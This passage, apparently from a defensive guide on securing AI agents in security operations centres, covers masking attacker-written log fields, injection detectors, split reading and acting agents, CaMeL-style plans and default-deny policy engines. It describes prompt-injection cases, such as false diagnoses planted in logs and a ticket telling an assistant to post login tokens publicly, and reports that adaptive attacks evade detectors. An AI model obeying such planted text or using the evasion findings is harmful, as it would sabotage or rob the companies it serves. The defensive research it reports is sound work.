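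Markers sent from outside the network also don't reach the fields that only an intruder could write to. An attacker who can run programs on a company computer can choose file names, command lines and scheduled tasks, which is where Nakajima hid text from the forensic agent. The team should therefore repeat the test from a spare computer with an ordinary employee's rights.

| Source | What an outsider can write | A harmless way to test it |
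|---|---|---|
| Web requests | The address requested, the browser name and the referring page | Request a page that does not exist, with a marker in each field |
| DNS names | The name being looked up | Look up a marker as a subdomain of the company's own domain |
| Attempted usernames | The username and domain in a failed sign-in | Fail a sign-in on each public service |
| Email | The sender's display name, subject, body and attachment names | Send a marked message from a private account |
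| Task names on infected machines | Task names and settings, file names and command lines | Create a harmless scheduled task on a spare computer |
| Tickets | The title, description and attachments | Open a ticket through the public form |
| Public error-reporting keys | Most of the error report | Send a test error using the key in the company's own web page |
| Threat feeds | Descriptions, malware names and linked reports | Add a marked entry to a private copy of the feed |

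The threat feed needs a private copy because a marker in a shared one would reach other companies.

Tickets deserve particular attention if they also start the agent, because the attacker then decides both when the agent begins work and what it reads first. Pasquini and colleagues consider this the easiest arrangement to attack. Error-reporting keys are easy to overlook because vendors describe them as harmless. Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)* says the company's keys are safe to keep public because they let people submit new events but not read stored ones. That protects the customer's data, but an attacker only needs to submit an event to plant text.

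Email can carry planted text past conventional filters. In *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026), the security company Darktrace sent an agent a message that had hidden instructions but no malware or malicious links, from a sender whose reputation raised no suspicion. Darktrace reports that its own email product detected the message by its unusual language and context.

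### AIOpsShield: from marker to label

AIOpsShield automatically finds and masks the data attackers control. Pasquini and colleagues built it to defend against AIOpsDoom, their attack that plants false diagnoses in error logs.

The tool does most of its work before the agent goes into service. A crawler explores the application and lists the places that accept input, and the engineers add any it missed. AIOpsShield then sends a marker through all of them, collects the application's logs, metrics and traces, and keeps the records in which the marker appears. One of these might be:

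"02:14:07 login failed: user kestrel-0417 is not registered, error 401"

A language model turns this record into a template, a pattern that matches the fixed words and captures the parts that change. The model names these parts, which here are the time, the username and the error code. The username held the marker, so AIOpsShield classes it as untrusted and the other two as trusted. For records in a strict format such as JSON, ordinary software can derive the template, and the model only names the parts.

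A pattern written for "kestrel-0417" might fail on an attacker's sentence, which can contain spaces, quotation marks and brackets. AIOpsShield therefore shows the model five versions of the record, each with a different random string of printable characters in place of the marker. Software checks that the pattern matches all five and captures the inserted text. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again. Attackers cannot influence the templates at this stage, because the model has not yet seen any text from outsiders. Pasquini and colleagues still advise having a person check the patterns, since the automatic tests cannot cover every input.

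While the agent is running, AIOpsShield processes log records before the agent reads them. When a record matches a template, the software replaces the untrusted part with a label, so the agent reads "user USERNAME-12 is not registered". The same text always gets the same label, even in later investigations. The agent can therefore notice that one username failed on forty machines without reading the username. The original record stays in the log store, where an analyst can open it.

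The setup produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. Pasquini and colleagues then repeated the attacks that had succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), and none succeeded.

This result is strong evidence that replacing the text works, but weaker evidence that the tool finds every field. The setup uses the same crawler and request generator as the attack, so the attack was unlikely to reach a field that the setup had missed. Pasquini and colleagues argue that a real defender would still have the advantage, because the defender can read the application's source code and the attacker usually cannot.

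A company also has to decide what happens to records that match no template. AIOpsShield masks only what it recognises, so if a software upgrade changes the log format, new records could reach the agent with the outsider's text intact. Withholding unrecognised records would prevent this, but the agent couldn't use them until somebody wrote a template. For an agent that can change live systems, withholding them and alerting an engineer is safer.

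### What masking costs the agent

Appendix D of the AIOpsShield paper measures whether masking makes the agent worse at its ordinary job. It uses 12 tasks from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of more than forty cloud-failure scenarios. In each task, the researchers put a fault into SocialNet or HotelReservation and asked an agent to detect, locate, explain or repair it. The agent, which used the Flash design with GPT-4.1, attempted each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without it, all without any attacks.

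The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without masking and 17 of 36 with it. The extra failure came on a task that the unmasked agent had also failed once, so chance may well explain it.

The test has little power to detect harm from masking, though. In five of the 12 tasks, the agent failed every time with or without masking, so masking could not have made it worse. The tasks also involved only two faults: a service set to the wrong network port and a missing database user. Company staff or their software cause faults like these, and visitors' input doesn't help diagnose them.

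AIOpsShield relies on the assumption that text from outsiders matters little to the diagnosis. That assumption often fails in security work, because the text may be the main evidence of an attack.

### A malicious command line

Suppose the program downloaded to ACC-PC-14 starts PowerShell with a 400-character command. The command decodes a hidden script, which fetches another file from 203.0.113.50 and runs it. The command ends with a comment stating that the IT department approved the change. The attacker wrote the whole command, and the EDR log records it in full.

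Replacing the command with a label removes the comment, but also the hidden script and the address. The agent learns only that an unfamiliar program started PowerShell, which many legitimate installers also do. It might dismiss a real attack for lack of evidence, much as the agents in section 2 dismissed alerts when their searches returned nothing.

Leaving the command unchanged is also risky. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's logs and had two of Google's 2026 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4, triage the alerts. The models were prompted to treat every field as untrusted data. Even when nobody had planted text, they wrongly closed 31 to 44% of the attacks they received. Planted instructions rarely made this worse, but cover stories in attacker-controlled fields did. The comment in the PowerShell command is a cover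 story of this kind.

A compromise is to use a parser, ordinary software that takes the command apart and passes on only values with a strict format, such as network addresses and file hashes.

| Treatment | What the model receives | What it can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | The full command, including the comment | That the command downloads and runs a file, though the comment may persuade it that this is legitimate |
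| Label only | The program started PowerShell with COMMAND-31, which also ran on two other machines | Where the command ran, but not what it did |
| Label and parser | COMMAND-31 has 400 characters, contains a hidden script, contacts 203.0.113.50 and fetches a file whose fingerprint matches known malware | That the command installed malware |

File hashes and IP addresses can't contain a sentence, so the parser should pass them to the model unchanged. Domain names can be up to 253 characters long, and an attacker can register one that spells out a claim. An attacker can also write a claim into a file name. The parser should therefore replace domains and file names with labels.

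An attacker can also hide an address in an encoding that the parser cannot read. If the parser reports only what it found, the model receives a short, clean record and may treat the command as harmless. The parser should also report how much of the command it could not decode, and software should send the alert to a person if that part is large.

### Labels that only a separate tool can resolve

An investigation often requires looking up a value that the agent should not read. A separate tool can hold the list that matches labels, such as DOMAIN-9, to the original text. The agent asks the tool to check DOMAIN-9 against a list of malicious domains, the tool substitutes the real name, and the agent receives "listed", "not listed" or "lookup failed". Blocking DOMAIN-9 can work the same way.

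The lookup must return a fixed answer, because the raw reply may contain more text from outsiders. A malware database may include comments from its users, and whoever runs a suspicious web server controls its replies. Such server replies were one way that planted text reached Nakajima's forensic agent.

Attackers also keep control of the value behind each label. They could still use it to get a supplier's domain blocked, as they could with a playbook (section 4), so the blocking tool needs its own list of domains it must not block.

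Software can also compare outsiders' text without showing it to the model. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an agent that investigates visits to decoy storage, which nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The design divides each cloud log into fields that the provider fills in, such as the credential used, and fields that the visitor fills in, such as a file name. The software groups events into sessions using only the provider's fields. To compare visitors' text, it uses a salted hash, a code computed from the text and a secret value, which reveals whether two entries match but not what they contain.

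Manivannan and Alharthi's design shortens the visitor's text, neutralises special characters and marks the text as data before passing it to the model. They do not hide the text altogether because they regard suppressing evidence as a failure too. Some risk remains, as Pandey and Bhujang's results with tagged fields showed. Manivannan and Alharthi's prototype does not yet include these protections, so they have not measured how well the design resists attack.

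A model can also search a log without reading most of it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, which shows the model a few sample lines so it can work out the format and write a search program. Ordinary software then runs the program over the whole log. If the program returns only a count, such as the number of failed sign-ins from one address, the answer contains no outsider's text. The samples can still contain planted text, and the program needs to run in isolation. For partly untrusted logs, the paper suggests removing suspected attacker-controlled text from the samples and having a person review programs before they run on critical sources.

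None of these methods helps much when the judgment depends on what the text means. Judging a phishing email requires reading what it asks the recipient to do, and much the same is true of an unfamiliar script. Either a person or a model with no access to the management plane can do this reading.

Masking therefore has to vary by field and by type of alert. A browser name is rarely worth showing to an agent investigating failed sign-ins, but it may identify the attacker's tool in a web attack. A sensible default is to mask every labelled field, then write a parser for the few that analysts use to judge alerts.

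Some alerts can also bypass the model. In Canale's full system, ordinary software combined signals from many logs into a risk score and sent the highest-scoring alerts straight to analysts. Across three simulated environments, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts this way. Gemini 4 judged the remaining 25 and closed none of them, but it closed four attacks across three new simulations.

### What injection detectors catch

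A simpler defence is a detector, a small model that scores each piece of text and flags likely injections before the agent reads them. A company can add one without changing the agent or writing templates.

Prompt Shields, Prompt Guard 2 and DataSentinel each missed all or most of AIOpsDoom's false diagnoses (section 4) when Pasquini and colleagues used them to check the system's output line by line. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

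Detectors also did poorly on Shah's planted cloud logs. Protect AI's classifier caught one of 32 attack texts and flagged a harmless log. Amazon's Bedrock filter did not inspect tool results, though a customer who had switched it on could easily have believed it was screening the logs.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) offers an explanation, based on testing a harmlessly worded instruction first alone and then inside a longer document, where it became an indirect injection. Protect AI's detector scored the instruction 0.523 out of 1 alone but only 0.070 inside the document. Prompt Guard 2 scored the embedded instruction at 0.005 or less. Prompt Guard 2's scores depended on how harmful the wording was and hardly at all on whether somebody had hidden an instruction in a document. A planted recommendation to upgrade a web server has no harmful wording to detect.

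A detector's published score can mislead a buyer. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles office, travel, banking and chat tasks, τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and BIPIA hides attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. For the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a language model, so the tool results were certain to be harmless. Liu then added attacks and replayed the same calls.

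The table shows how many injections four of the detectors caught when Liu set each one's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

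PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which explains its high score on that benchmark. The data also included 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those texts appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught them no more often than texts that were not in its training data. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on inputs that resembled an agent's, none of them from the three benchmarks.

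These figures favour the detectors because Liu set each threshold on the same harmless text used in the test, and the attacks were fixed in advance. The benchmarks also contain no security logs, so Horizon-Labs' lead may not carry over to a SOC.

False alarms are likely to be more common in a SOC, where harmless records often describe attacks. At its default setting, Prompt Guard 2 flagged fewer than 1% of Liu's harmless tool results. It flagged 15% of the hardest harmless examples in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which includes harmless text about security. Two detectors trained specifically on injections flagged 38% and 47% of them, but caught far more attacks than Prompt Guard 2.

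Even a low rate adds up over an investigation. If a detector flags 1% of harmless results and the agent reads 40 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%,

assuming that the errors are independent.

Attackers who adapt to the detector do even better. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a tool that automatically searches for injections that work on web-browsing agents. The best detectors caught 14%, 22% and 32% of the injections it found, despite near-perfect reported results in their own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past every detector it tested, including several used together. The paper still describes detectors as useful for blocking unsophisticated attempts, and much of the text malware authors have planted so far is crude.

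A company can choose a detector by repeating Liu's method on its own data. The company can replay the searches from old investigations, plant false diagnoses and cover stories in the labelled fields, and count how many of these plants the detector catches at a false-alarm rate the analysts can tolerate.

How the software responds to a flag matters as much as the detector's score. Many products drop the flagged text, which in a SOC would let attackers hide their own records from the agent by adding an obvious injection to each request. A flag on a username or browser name is also useful evidence, because ordinary visitors have no reason to put instructions for an AI system there. The software should mask the flagged field, keep the rest of the record and send the alert to a person.

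## Limiting what the agent can do with its permissions

Masking and detectors make a hijack less likely, but some planted text will still get through. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. On that assumption, the damage depends on the agent's credentials, so a company can work it out without testing the model.

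### Listing what each credential allows

A list of what the agent can do should start from the credentials it holds rather than the tools it normally uses. For each credential, an engineer writes down the worst single action it allows and how many systems that action can reach. The engineer can find both in the console that issued the credential. A tool's description may mention only isolating a machine, even though the token it uses can also run scripts.

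A realistic company size helps with the counting. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, a design for a SOC agent, used 58 days of records from a real network with 17,684 computers and 12,425 users. Suppose a company of that size, with 240 public DNS names, has given one agent these credentials:

| Credential | Worst single action | What the action reaches |
|---|---|---|
| SIEM search | Read any log | Changes nothing, but exposes records from the whole company |
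| EDR response role | Send one script to every computer | 17,684 computers |
| Directory role | Disable all accounts in one bulk change | 12,425 accounts |
| DNS editor | Replace all the public records | 240 names, including email and remote access |
| Ticket writer | Put false instructions in a ticket | Any person or agent that acts on the ticket |

A credential that can create accounts or change roles gives its holder more access than its own permissions suggest, because the holder can also use whatever permissions the new account or role has. The Stryker attackers went from an Intune administrator's account to one with global rights this way. Dehghantanha also links overly broad tokens to lateral movement, in which an intruder uses one system to get into others.

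### A separate identity for each agent

AWS's *Agentic security* recommends that every agent have its own identity, with temporary and narrowly limited credentials. If an agent borrows the SOAR software's account instead, the logs will not show which of the two gave an order, and the company cannot suspend one without stopping the other.

On AWS, an agent's standing role applies to everything the agent does. AWS explains that the agent's software can exchange this role for temporary credentials with tighter limits, and can give each MCP connection different credentials. The connection used to search logs then never has permission to isolate a machine.

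The short lifetime mostly protects against theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. It does little against a hijacked agent, which can use its token within seconds, so the limits on what the token permits matter more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends fitting permissions to the current task and requiring explicit authorisation for anything beyond it. For the accounts clerk's alert, the company's software could issue a one-hour credential that lets the agent isolate only ACC-PC-14 and disable only her account. The software should choose those limits itself, because planted text could persuade the agent to request wider ones.

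The drawback is that the agent discovered the warehouse manager's account only during the investigation, so it could not disable the account until someone widened its credential. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* adds that granting and revoking permissions for each task is poorly suited to recurring work, which accounts for much of agents' usefulness.

### A reading agent and an acting agent

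Even with narrow credentials, the same model still reads attackers' text and directs actions. AWS advises splitting this work between two agents, one that reads outsiders' content and has only read access, and another that directs trusted actions.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model plans and calls tools without ever seeing that text. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model can pass the label to a tool without reading the answer, as with masked domain names (section 5). The software can instead restrict the answer to a yes or no, a number or a category from a list, and show that to the privileged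 model.

In a SOC, the reading agent could fill in a form with the alert's number, the machine's identifier, an attack type from a fixed list, a verdict and the numbers of the supporting log entries. Software would check that the machine exists in the inventory and pass the form to the acting agent. The form leaves so little to interpret that a playbook can often replace the acting agent.

The form must not have a free-text box. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed why, using three agents running GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. A user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. One agent fetched the applications from a database that contained a planted instruction, and another sent the message. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the sending agent, which treated the whole request as its user's wishes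 and also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

Each agent had its own protection against injection, which did not cover text passed between agents. When Peters-Gill and colleagues routed this text through a separate channel, hidden from the next agent's planning model, none of their attacks succeeded. A reading agent that hands over its findings as a well-written paragraph therefore gives much less protection than the system diagram suggests.

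A form also loses information. If the reading agent finds the warehouse manager's mail forwarding and the form has no entry for it, the acting agent cannot remove the forwarding. An analyst can still read the full notes but has to do the rest by hand.

### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Another approach lets one system both read and act, but has it choose its actions before it reads anything untrusted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant commits to two tool calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a third call or change the recipient, though it can still rewrite the body of the email.

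CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a check on the values that go into each call. Suppose an analyst asks the agent to isolate the computer in an alert if the file it downloaded is known malware. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads only the request and the tool descriptions, then writes a short program. The program fetches the alert, looks up the file's fingerprint and isolates the machine if the fingerprint is on the list.
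2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. If the program needs something from free text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which can only return a value.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin, and the label stays attached when the program computes something new from the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with rules that people wrote for that tool.

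*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can change only the value it returns. Planted text might therefore supply the wrong machine name, but a rule could reject any name that did not come from the EDR's own identifier field. In GhostJacking, the analyst had asked for a review of blocked requests. A program for that task would have had no step that changes DNS, and the false finding could not have added one.

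Labels are easy to lose in less strict designs. In *Agent Skill Security* (2026), a tracker no longer detected sensitive data after a model paraphrased it. CaMeL labels whatever the quarantined model returns, so rewording does not remove the label.

### What the tests of CaMeL found

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran CaMeL and several related designs, including their own, also called CapLite, on 15 models with downloadable weights. They used AgentDojo, the simulated office assistant that Liu also used to test detectors. Progent, one of these designs, has the agent's own model write a list of permitted tool calls and update it after every call.

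| Design | Successful attacks, of 13,935 | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

Progent let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models because the models wrote bad permission lists. Larger models did not write safer lists. Among the Qwen3 models, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest to 14.2% on the largest, since the larger models were also more likely to follow planted instructions. CaMeL enforced its rules, but the models often wrote programs that would not run. The worst model did this in 68% of attempts.

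CapLite uses fixed rules to derive its permissions from the tools' documentation. The model commits to its changes before reading any results, and software refuses a change unless the user's request names its target. An analyst would have to name ACC-PC-14 in the request before the agent could isolate it. Deployers should have people or fixed software write the permissions, not the agent's own model.

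Thirteen of the 15 models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and all ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the completion rates are a poor guide to how a leading commercial model would perform. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the strongest two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 (both 2026). On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Older models account for nearly all of that change. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 (2025) and none against GPT-5.5.

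*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows a similar trade-off between security and task completion. CaMeL cut the success rate of newly generated attacks from 17.5% to 2.5%, but only 27.5% of tasks were completed. With PromptArmor, which has a model find and remove planted instructions, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and 90% of tasks were completed. PromptArmor could be a sensible choice for an agent that only drafts reports, but 7.5% is far too high for one that can change a company's DNS. Even 2.5% is worrying there if an attacker can keep trying.

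CaMeL also takes work to set up. *AutoDojo* (2026) left it out of one comparison because it needs extensive rules for each set of tools. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that developers had so far applied such designs only where the tools are few and well defined. That description fits a SOC's containment actions but not its investigations.

### Why a fixed plan does not suit an investigation

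The agent that handled the accounts clerk's alert reached the warehouse manager's mail forwarding only because it based each search on the result of the previous one. A program written from the original alert would have investigated only the clerk. But every result also contained text that an outsider might have written.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that an agent debugging software cannot plan every step in advance. In their example, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The agent learns that the crash happens only on the live system, so it needs a log nobody had listed, and that log determines which files to open next. Planning a branch for every possibility is impractical, and it lets an attacker choose between the branches by changing the data. Permissions have a similar problem. *Engineering Robustness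 into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) points out that if an email refers the agent to a document it has no access to, permissions fixed at the start won't cover it.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these defences reduce task completion, using 60 new shopping, software and everyday tasks in which the next step depends on something the agent has just read. Without a defence or an attack, GPT-4o (2024) completed 53% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) 52% and Claude Sonnet 3.5 (2024) 60%. With CaMeL, none of the three models completed any. They completed between 7% and 25% with Progent, and between 30% and 37% with DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can revise it.

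Li and colleagues built every task to need replanning, so CaMeL's score of zero on them does not predict its performance on a SOC's whole workload. AgentDojo has the opposite bias, since only 6 of its 97 tasks need replanning. A company can estimate how often its own investigations need replanning by taking fifty closed ones and counting those for which an analyst could have written out every step from the alert alone.

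A model that never sees its results also cannot judge whether they are sufficient, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note for an agent that answers questions from a database. This would be a serious problem for a SOC agent, because mistaking an empty result for proof of safety was already the most common error in triage (section 2).

Xiang and colleagues suggest letting the agent change its plan if a second model approves each change. The second model would see only a structured description of the change, not the text that prompted it. This may work, but it is a proposal in a position paper. An existing SOC can more easily give the investigating agent read-only access, let it choose each search after reading the last result, and apply the fixed plan to containment, where a handful of actions cover most cases.

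Some designs also limit the steps the system can take during an investigation. In SENTINEL-RL, a separately trained component picks each step from a list of five: query the EDR, the user directory, a threat-intelligence source or the firewall, or give a verdict. Software blocks the verdict until two different sources support it, and the language model only explains the result. Planted text cannot make such a system take a step outside the list, but the system also cannot follow a good lead that requires one.

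### A policy engine that refuses by default

Containment still needs a check that does not depend on either agent. A policy engine is ordinary software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call according to written rules. Under a default-deny policy, it refuses every call that no rule allows.

In September 2026 Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS published guidance on agents with three AWS security specialists. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, they consider default-deny at the tool call the most critical design pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, any call that is not explicitly allowed is blocked. They do not count instructions in a prompt as a safeguard, because a model can ignore them. For running default-deny rules at scale, they name Cedar, a language for writing permissions, and Open Policy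 Agent, a general-purpose policy engine. AWS has a commercial interest here, but the principle is much older than its products, and Open Policy Agent is free.

A gateway between the agent and its tools receives each call and requests a decision from the engine. The engine receives the agent's identity, the tool, the arguments and facts from the company's own records, such as whether a machine is a laptop or a server. If the engine allows the call, the gateway makes it with a credential that the agent never holds, because an agent with both the credential and a way to run commands could bypass the gateway. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) warns that once an application can run arbitrary commands, blocking particular tasks becomes very hard, since the application can write a script that performs the blocked task.

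For an agent that handles alerts like the clerk's, the rules might be:

1. The agent may search the SIEM and read EDR records from the 30 days before the alert.
2. The agent may isolate one machine at a time if the inventory lists it as a staff computer and the EDR itself raised an alert on it in the past hour. The limit is three machines an hour and ten a day.
3. The agent may disable an account if the sign-in service raised an alert on it in the past hour, unless the account belongs to an administrator or a piece of software. The limit is five accounts a day.
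4. The agent may block one outside domain on the company's internal DNS for 24 hours, unless the domain is on a list of suppliers and essential services. The limit is five domains a day.
5. The agent may add notes to the ticket for its current alert.

No rule covers public DNS records, scanning exemptions, detection rules, deleting logs or the agent's own permissions, so the engine blocks actions on all of them. A list of forbidden actions would have to name each one, and would miss any new ones the vendor added in its next release.

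The conditions depend on records that the agent cannot change. A rule that allowed isolation "when the agent has judged the alert malicious" would not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent itself makes that judgement. Anyone who can edit the inventory can weaken rule 2 by relabelling a server as a laptop.

A rule protects only the arguments it checks. Xiang and colleagues discuss a CaMeL rule for sending money that checks where the recipient's name came from but not where the amount came from, so planted text could raise the payment. A SOC would make the same mistake with a rule for firewall changes that checks the start of an address range but not its size, which could let an agent block half the internet in one permitted call. The CaMeL rule was also too strict, since it refused to pay a genuine bill whose recipient appeared only on the invoice. Engineers should expect both kinds of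 error and test new rules on old incidents before enforcing them.

### Sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication

Default-deny rules check each call separately, but an attacker can do harm by combining several permitted calls. Rittenhouse and Johnson also warn against giving one agent sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, a combination Willison named the "lethal trifecta". The untrusted content can carry an attacker's instruction to send the sensitive data to the outside, so removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

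*Agentic AI and Security* describes an internal issue tracker that automatically copied in support tickets from the public. Somebody submitted a ticket that told an assistant reading it to search for text resembling login tokens and post it in a comment the public could see. Submitting the ticket, searching and commenting were all ordinary uses of the tracker.

A response agent tends, almost by definition, to read untrusted text, have access to private data and communicate with outside systems. The logs it reads contain text from attackers, as well as employees' names, internal addresses and sometimes passwords that people typed into the wrong field. The agent communicates externally whenever it checks a file in a public malware database, opens a suspicious page or emails a supplier. Even looking up a domain name sends that name to a server the domain's owner controls, and the name can contain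 stolen data.

Splitting the agent as described above removes the combination. The reading agent can still read the logs but has no direct internet access. A lookup tool sends data outside, but only file fingerprints and network addresses, and only to a fixed set of services. The acting agent receives no raw text. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such restrictions make agents less useful. In a SOC, the main loss is that the agent can no longer follow an attacker's links, but an analyst can do that from an isolated computer.

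The rule is meant to prevent data theft, so a deployer who relies on it alone will not be protected against sabotage. An agent with no sensitive data and no internet access could still isolate every computer in the company if it held the EDR role and read one log containing an attacker's instructions.

### Redesigning one agent

Suppose the company with 17,684 computers and 240 public DNS names has an agent with only two powers, isolating machines and editing DNS. One model reads raw logs and issues the commands through the account that the SOAR software already used. If an attacker hijacks the agent with a planted log, it can isolate every computer and redirect all the DNS names, even though its normal work might be six isolations a day and one DNS change a month.

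The engineers start the redesign with the agent's right to edit DNS records. The agent has this right because analysts wanted to stop staff computers from reaching attackers' domains. Blocking those domains on the company's internal DNS is enough, so the engineers revoke the agent's right to edit the public records and leave those changes to the network team.

Next they split the agent in two. A reading agent searches masked logs and fills in a form, and it has no credential that can change anything. An acting agent receives the form and can ask the gateway to isolate one machine or block one domain, under rules 2 and 4 above. The gateway holds the credentials, which expire after an hour.

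| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| What the acting model reads | Raw logs | A form with fixed fields |
| Computers a hijack could isolate in a day | 17,684 | 10 |
| Public DNS names it could redirect | 240 | 0 |
| Outside domains it could block in a day | Any number | 5, none of them on the protected list |

The ten computers are about one in every 1,770. An attacker also cannot freely choose which ten, because the EDR must have raised an alert on each one in the past hour. To target particular machines, the attacker would need a foothold on them or a way to trigger false alerts there.

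These figures assume that the agent can reach the EDR console only through the gateway. If the agent can still read the old account's token in a configuration file, the true figure is 17,684 again. To check, an engineer can use the agent's identity to attempt an eleventh isolation, a change to the public DNS and a direct connection to the EDR console, all of which should fail.

The limits will sometimes hinder a real response. If malware spreads to 200 computers in an hour, the agent will isolate only three. For that case, the company can prepare a playbook that isolates every machine on which the EDR has found the same malicious file. A person starts the playbook, and text in the logs cannot change its steps, so it can safely have a higher limit than the agent.

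### False findings remain

Least privilege limits the commands an agent can run, but an attacker can make the agent give a false report without running any. In Nakajima's forensic tests, a role with fewer rights stopped the attacks that ran commands but not those that hid a threat or blamed a legitimate program. Stronger designs such as CapLite and CaMeL have the same gap. In 20 of AgentDojo's 949 attack cases, the attacker only wants a sentence to appear in the agent's final answer, and Xu and colleagues left these cases out of their attack figures because CapLite does not defend against them. CaMeL's fixed program would still deliver a summary that planted text had distorted.

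In the redesigned system, a hijacked reading agent could still mark the clerk's alert as harmless. Nobody would isolate ACC-PC-14, the policy engine would have no tool call to refuse, and the intruder would keep control of the machine. Many attackers would prefer this to having a laptop wrongly isolated, because somebody would notice the isolation.

Closing an alert is also a tool call, so the policy engine can address part of this problem. It can enforce the check that Pandey and Bhujang proposed and refuse a closure that rests only on fields outsiders can write. But it cannot stop an agent from closing an alert by citing a genuine record from the company's travel calendar and leaving out the download.

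## Deciding which actions need human approval

A policy engine can allow a tool call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. If it held every call, the analysts on duty would have to read every request, and the agent could act no faster than they did. Companies therefore need to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it should never take.

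### Undoing, reach and delay

Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the company Dariel, told IT-Online that companies should automate according to consequence. The agent's authority should narrow as actions become harder to reverse, reach further or change who has access to what. Adding the cost of waiting gives three questions to ask about each action:

1. If the action is a mistake, how long will it take to get everything working again?
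2. How many people and systems does it affect, including those that depend on the target?
3. What could an intruder do in the time a person needs to answer?

The first two questions help estimate C, the cost of a false alarm in the formula from section 2. The third helps estimate D, the damage avoided by acting at once.

The first question is easy to answer too optimistically, because reversing a command can be much quicker than reversing its effects. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its EDR software a faulty configuration update, which crashed the Windows computers that received it. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had by then affected about 8.5 million devices. Many customers recovered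 within hours, but CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

CrowdStrike's software expected 20 input fields, but an update supplied 21, and a bug in the program that checked updates let it through. No attacker or language model was involved. The company had trusted that check partly because earlier updates of the same kind had worked. It already released new versions of the software in stages, but it did not stage this kind of update, which was meant to respond quickly to new threats. Afterwards it began staging these updates too, starting with a small group of machines, and gave customers more control over when updates arrive. A limit on how many machines one change can reach in its first hour would have reduced the damage without anyone having to foresee the bug.

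The table applies the three questions to a typical SOC agent. When an action needs approval, the gateway holds the call until a person approves it. The agent's credentials should not include permission for actions marked "never".

| Action | If it is a mistake | What it reaches | Cost of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate one staff laptop | Reconnected in minutes | One person | High: the intruder can move on | Automatic, within limits |
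| Disable an ordinary account | Restored in minutes | One person | High | Automatic, within limits |
| Block an outside domain for 24 hours | Expires by itself | Staff who use that domain | Medium | Automatic, except for protected domains |
| Isolate a server | Reconnected in minutes, but work stops meanwhile | Everyone who uses the service | High | Approved by a person |
| Disable an administrator account | Needs another administrator | The systems that person runs, and perhaps the response itself | High | Approved by a person |
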